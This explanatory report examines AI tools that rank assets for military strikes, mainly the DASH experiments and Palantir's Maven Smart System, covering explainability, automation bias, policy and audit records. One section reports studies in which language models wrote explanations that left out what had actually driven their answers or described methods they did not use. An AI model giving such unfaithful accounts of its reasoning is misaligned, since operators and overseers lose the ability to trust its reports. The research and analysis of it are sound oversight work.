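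Longer chains also conflict with advice from Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who then ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes. He argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine for keeping uses of AI narrow at first, so that operators still know roughly what the result should look like. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that the tools suggested assets he would not have thought of, such as a satellite in place of a reconnaissance aircraft, but that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. A recommender may be most useful when it suggests an unfamiliar asset, but the operator is then least likely to notice a factor it has left out.

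Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another sprint, held in July 2026. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario while the crew was working. Such changes make out-of-date information a more pressing problem, because a plan that was permitted when the software ranked it may be forbidden a few minutes later.

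### Confidence without counts

The public accounts contain very little about the explanations. DefenseScoop's reporter, who watched part of DASH 2, wrote that the software often gave reasons for its rankings and that these made battle managers more confident. The reporter doesn't describe the reasons or say whether the software disclosed anything it had left out. At MASH, operators had the job of testing the tools' decision logic, but Henley doesn't describe how it appeared on screen.

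More confidence, like a higher trust rating, doesn't show that crews judged the recommendations any better. Neither does the rise in trust that Henley reports from DASH 3. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, said her trust grew as she saw outputs that were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her trust sounds sensible and limited, but her comment doesn't show whether she could tell which 20 percent needed changing.

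The Department of War reports that researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2, but it gives no figures for workload or teamwork. The MASH analysis was still under way when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. In the July 2026 sprint, software showed participants measurements of the decision process after each trial, but Henley reports no accuracy results. None of these accounts covers how often crews accepted valid recommendations or refused invalid ones. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) find the same lack of information across the field and attribute it to security rules and commercial secrecy.

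The Air Force may already have much of the data it needs to calculate both rates. Evaluators judged whether the tools' recommendations were valid, and the final runs of DASH 2 compared crews with and without the tools. If the researchers also recorded which recommendation each crew chose, they could count hits and correct rejections from the existing logs. Counting them will be harder in later sprints, because Ohlund wants problems with "no perfect answer", and evaluators may disagree about whether a crew was right to reject a recommendation. The researchers could still include a few recommendations with a definite fault, such as using an infrared weapon when there is cloud cover.

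## Ranked strike options in the Maven Smart System

None of the tools in the 2025 DASH experiments was ready for operational use, but the US military was already using a system that ranks assets for strikes, the Maven Smart System. The American data company Palantir builds Maven for the Pentagon. It puts intelligence, imagery and the positions of friendly forces on one map, and includes a recommender that ranks the assets. Officials talk openly about how many people use Maven and how many targets it has helped to strike, but much less is public about how the recommender produces its rankings or how much of the reasoning behind a ranking operators see.

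### From a detected target to a ranked list

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects of interest in drone video. Google worked on it first but left in 2018 after protests by its employees, and Palantir took its place. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington pieced together how the present system works from demonstrations, reporting and unpublished Palantir documents. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a strike goes through these steps:

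1. Image-recognition software finds a possible target in drone video or satellite imagery and draws a yellow box around it.
2. The user selects the target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks assets that could strike it.
3. The user compares the assets by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface.

Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* calls the algorithm the AI Asset Tasking Recommender and says it proposes a weapons platform and a munition for each target. This is much the same choice as in DASH 2. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the process in March 2026. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, he describes this step as identifying "what the best asset to prosecute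 a target looks like".

Use of Maven grew quickly in 2026. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In a March memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set the end of September as the deadline for making Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. On 1 October, a new licence opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO acquired a version in 2025, and Poland had signed its own contract by the end of November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

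The US military also used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. Stanley credits Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. This figure doesn't show how many of those strikes used the recommender, or how often operators chose the asset it ranked first. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of how it used AI tools in the conflict.

### What the public displays show

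An operator who wants to know why one asset ranks above another can find part of the answer in the public demonstrations.

| Information | What it would tell the operator | In the public accounts cited here |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the candidates | Which asset the system prefers | Described |
| Time to strike, distance and fuel | How the candidates differ on these three points | Described |
| Weights | Whether the system's priorities match the commander's | Not described |
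| Scores and margins | How close the choice was | Not described |
| Excluded assets, with reasons | Whether an asset failed a hard constraint or was missing from the data | Not described |
| Uncertainty | How far the figures could be wrong | Not described |
| Factors not checked | What the operator still has to find out | Not described |
| Effect on other tasks | Whether another strike needs the asset more | Not described |

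The real system may well show everything in the table. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's demonstration did not cover the full scope of the platform. The Pentagon declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about Maven, citing operational security, and Palantir referred questions to the Pentagon. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the ability to build personal displays as a defining function of systems like Maven, so one headquarters may have a column for margins that another lacks.

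The three figures that the demonstrations show are useful because operators understand their units. Suppose the system ranks Aircraft P above Aircraft Q for a strike (the figures are invented).

| Rank | Aircraft | Time to strike | Distance | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 14 minutes | 160 km | 1.9 tonnes |
| 2 | Q | 11 minutes | 150 km | 2.3 tonnes |

The operator can see that sending P would take three minutes longer than sending Q and use 0.4 tonnes less fuel, but not whether the fuel saving is why P ranked first. The system may have ranked P first because Q carries the last weapon of its kind at the base. If P had been worse than Q on all three figures, the operator would at least have known that the ranking depended on something not shown on the screen.

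It is also unclear whether the three figures are criteria in the ranking or only information displayed beside it. If they are criteria, they overlap, because a more distant aircraft usually takes longer to arrive and burns more fuel. Giving each a separate weight would then count closeness three times, and an operator would be wrong to think that the system gave equal importance to three separate qualities.

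CSIS describes the recommender as ranking assets "for a given strike". If it considers each strike separately, it could rank the same aircraft first for several targets at once. Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which means many of those strikes must have competed for the same aircraft. Another part of the system, or the staff, may resolve these conflicts. Either way, an operator who sees only the ranking for one target can't tell why the top-ranked aircraft was assigned to another.

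### When a language model writes the reason

Maven also includes large language models, which generate text in response to a request. CSIS describes one tool that gives users an assistant with access to their organisation's information, and another that lets people build functions around a language model without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can help analysts develop courses of action. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes a narrower role for Claude, the Anthropic model that Maven used, as an add-on that simplifies the operator's work and does not itself recommend targets.

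Neither account describes a language model giving reasons for the ranking of assets. But an operator with an on-screen assistant might ask it why P came first. If the assistant has only the order and the three displayed figures, it may well reply that P came first because it saves fuel. P does save fuel, so an operator who checked the figures would find nothing wrong. The explanation is still false if the system ranked P first because that kept Q's weapon in reserve. In the DASH cloud example, the explanation at least reported what had determined the ranking.

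Research on models' explanations of their own answers gives reason to expect this problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint had evidently changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the amount of detail in an explanation did not show that it was faithful.

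*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on comparisons, which are closer to the choice between P and Q. Models answered whether one thing was larger or later than another, then separately answered the same question with the two things reversed. Some models answered "yes" both times and gave a coherent argument for each answer. The rate of such contradictions was 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. These results look much better than those from the hint experiment, but they measure a different failure, since a model can be consistent about P and Q and still give the wrong reason for preferring P.

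Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's explanation with its internal workings. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of its computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That method also gives the right answer, but the model hadn't used it.

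All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Each model in the experiments was also explaining its own answer, whereas in Maven a separate algorithm appears to produce the ranking. A language model asked about that ranking would have no direct access to the reasons for it, but the algorithm may have calculated scores that the software can save. If so, an explanation could use those scores instead of relying on the language model's account.

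For the bridge task, a simple program could fill in a template from the saved values: "B scores 0.68 and A scores 0.67. B gains 0.12 on fuel and 0.04 on detectability, and loses 0.15 on time." A language model could make this easier to read, but it might add a reason or reverse a comparison, so the software should check the model's text against the values before displaying it. For example, it could give both aircraft the same rating on the criterion the text names, then score them again.

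| Reason given for choosing B | B's lead if A and B rate equally on that criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower fuel use | −0.11 | B needed this advantage to win |
| Harder to detect | −0.03 | B needed this advantage to win |
| Earlier arrival | +0.16 | False: time counted against B |

The check can be too strict. If B had two large advantages, it might still win with only one of them, even though both contributed to its score. The breakdown of the score would show both contributions. Neither method would reveal a factor missing from the scoring, such as cloud cover, and neither would work if a language model had produced the ranking directly, with no scores to save.

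Developers would also need to repeat their tests whenever the model changes, because a replacement could write equally fluent reasons from the same data and make different mistakes. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026 after a dispute over limits on the use of Claude, and DefenseScoop reported that the department was poised to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

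### Faster work by fewer people

The best-known claim about Maven is that it enabled a targeting cell of about 20 people to match the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The claim comes from research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped to develop Maven during a series of exercises, as Probasco describes in *Building the Tech Coalition*. It compares an exercise with a war, and the version that CSIS quotes doesn't give either cell's error rate. But the difference is so large that Maven has probably saved a great deal of work even if the true ratio is much smaller.

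Some of that work was collecting information. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. A system that does the collecting could leave them much more time to judge recommendations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that planners of ammunition resupply could likewise use the time saved to react faster or to review plans and look for alternatives.

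Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that commanders may not use the time saved for review. Because software speeds up some steps so much, leaders may underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgements need. If they cut staff to match, the unit will also find it harder to cope when the system fails. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect a form of automation bias in which officers stop double-checking because they assume the system "already cross-checks everything". They suggest that well-designed interfaces, training and certification could at least partly reduce automation bias. An interface alone may not be enough, since fuller reasons did not help people refuse more bad advice in the Western Australian experiments.

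The severity of the time pressure depends on which figures one uses. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people did nothing but review them, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. But 13,000 targets in 38 days is only about 14 an hour. At that rate, 20 people on duty around the clock could spend about 84 minutes of staff time on each. The pace of strikes in the war therefore did not make careful review impossible, but it would become so if commanders expected staff to keep up with everything the software could produce.

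Combining many systems into one may also remove a safeguard. Stanley said that staff used to move information by hand among eight or nine systems. That was slow and must have introduced errors, but staff could also notice an error when two systems disagreed. Maven has since replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). If Maven merges two conflicting entries into one, the operator will never learn of the conflict. The display should show both entries and their sources.

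Early in the war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 175 people, according to Defense One. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once been part of the neighboring military base but was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school became a target. Defense One concludes that Maven let planners move faster than they could verify their information. That may be right, but planners who work slowly can also rely on outdated information, and Defense One doesn't report what Maven displayed for this target. Explaining an allocation might not reveal this kind of error, because a comparison of weapons by time, distance and fuel can be correct even if the target should never have been on the list.

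Operators may eventually have a smaller part in these decisions. Palantir says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, and the Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. If planners applied this to the choice of an asset, the system would go ahead with its top candidate unless somebody objected, so an operator who had not yet read the reasons would accept the recommendation by default.

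### What the official rules require

Three official texts are relevant to whether the Pentagon or NATO must explain a recommendation like Maven's, but none lists what a display must show.

| Text | What it requires | Does it cover a recommender? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (Pentagon, 2023) | Human judgement over the use of force, and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand | Only if the recommender counts as part of a weapon system | Due for replacement by September 2026 |
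| Principle of traceability (Pentagon, 2020) | Staff who understand the technology, and methods and data sources that others can audit | Yes | Uncertain since January 2026 |
| Principle of explainability and traceability (NATO, 2021) | AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Yes | Kept when NATO revised its strategy in 2024 |

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Maven's recommender doesn't fit that definition, because a person selects the target and orders the strike. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A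 guided missile that Maven proposes may therefore fall under the directive, even though the recommender itself doesn't.

The boundary between planner and weapon is open to argument. The directive's description of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that point out possible targets to operators or prioritize selected targets, and Maven does similar work. With a person's approval, it can also send target information and fire orders directly to artillery units. A closer connection between planner and weapon strengthens the case for treating them as one system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

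Even if the directive did cover the recommender, the strictest checks would probably not apply. With some exceptions, autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive either review for urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from these reviews, and a recommender that leaves the choice to a person would most likely count as one. The directive's testing requirements would still apply, because they also cover semi-autonomous weapons. Testers could then check whether operators understand a ranking and measure how often they reject a bad one.

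On 5 June 2026, however, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. A new version may therefore have replaced the 2023 wording. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego objected that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit human judgement over the use of force. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but a recommender could meet all four conditions without giving the operator any reasons for its recommendations.

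Unlike the directive, the Pentagon's AI principles cover AI in general, not only weapons. The principle of traceability calls for staff to have an appropriate understanding of how a system works and how it was built. That would entitle a headquarters to documents about Maven's recommender, but it doesn't clearly entitle an operator to know why the system ranked P above Q. The principles' standing is also less certain than it was. A January 2026 order required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* took this to imply that the Pentagon would reassess earlier restraints.

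NATO's principle is the closest of the three to a duty to explain. It covers AI applications in general, so it should apply to NATO's version of Maven, and it calls for review, verification and validation. But its qualifier "appropriately" leaves the standard almost entirely open. One official might accept a three-column comparison, while another might also expect weights and exclusions. NATO or a national buyer such as Poland could settle this by specifying in the contract what the display must show.

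### What a saved record would allow a reviewer to establish

An investigator who asks months later why an operator chose P needs to know what the system showed at the time. They can't find out by running the ranking again, because aircraft will have moved, the data will have changed and developers may have updated the software. The system has to save the information when it makes the recommendation. Maven may already do this, but the public accounts cited here don't mention it.

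| What the system saves | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|
| Every candidate, including excluded ones, with ratings, weights and scores | Whether the ranking followed from the system's own values, and whether it wrongly excluded a better asset |
| The source and date of each entry used | Whether the ranking relied on old or conflicting information |
| The screen as the operator saw it, including any text from a language model | Whether the operator could have noticed the fault, and whether the stated reason matched the scores |
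| The details the operator opened, the choice made and the time taken | Whether there was a chance to check, and whether review times are getting shorter |
| Versions of the software and language model | Whether a fault began with an update |

Saving the ranking and the screen separately helps determine who was responsible. If the system had a storm warning for P's route but didn't display it, and the operator sent P, the ranking data alone would suggest that the operator ignored the warning. The saved screen would show that they never saw it. A record can protect operators as well as expose their mistakes, and it would also help commanders, whom NSPM-11 makes personally accountable for meeting its conditions.

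The record can't show whether an entry was true. In a case like Minab, it could show that the target came from an old database entry, but somebody would still need a recent image to learn that the building was a school. It also can't show what the operator was thinking. An operator may open the weather report without reading it, or may hear the forecast at a briefing and open nothing. Asking operators for a short reason when they refuse the top candidate would provide some of this information, though people in a hurry will probably type very little.

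Across many decisions, the same records could provide the counts of hits and correct rejections that public accounts of Maven lack. The system would have to save refused recommendations as well as those that led to a strike. Reviewers would also have to judge each recommendation by what could be known at the time, because a sound choice can turn out badly.

Collecting enough wrong recommendations would take work. Suppose a command saves 13,000 recommendations and 5 percent of them are wrong (an invented share). A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 wrong ones, and the estimate of how many of those operators refused could be off by about 25 percentage points in either direction. With a sample of 1,000, it could still be off by about 14 points. Trainers could get more cases with less work by inserting faulty recommendations into exercises and using the saved records to see who noticed.
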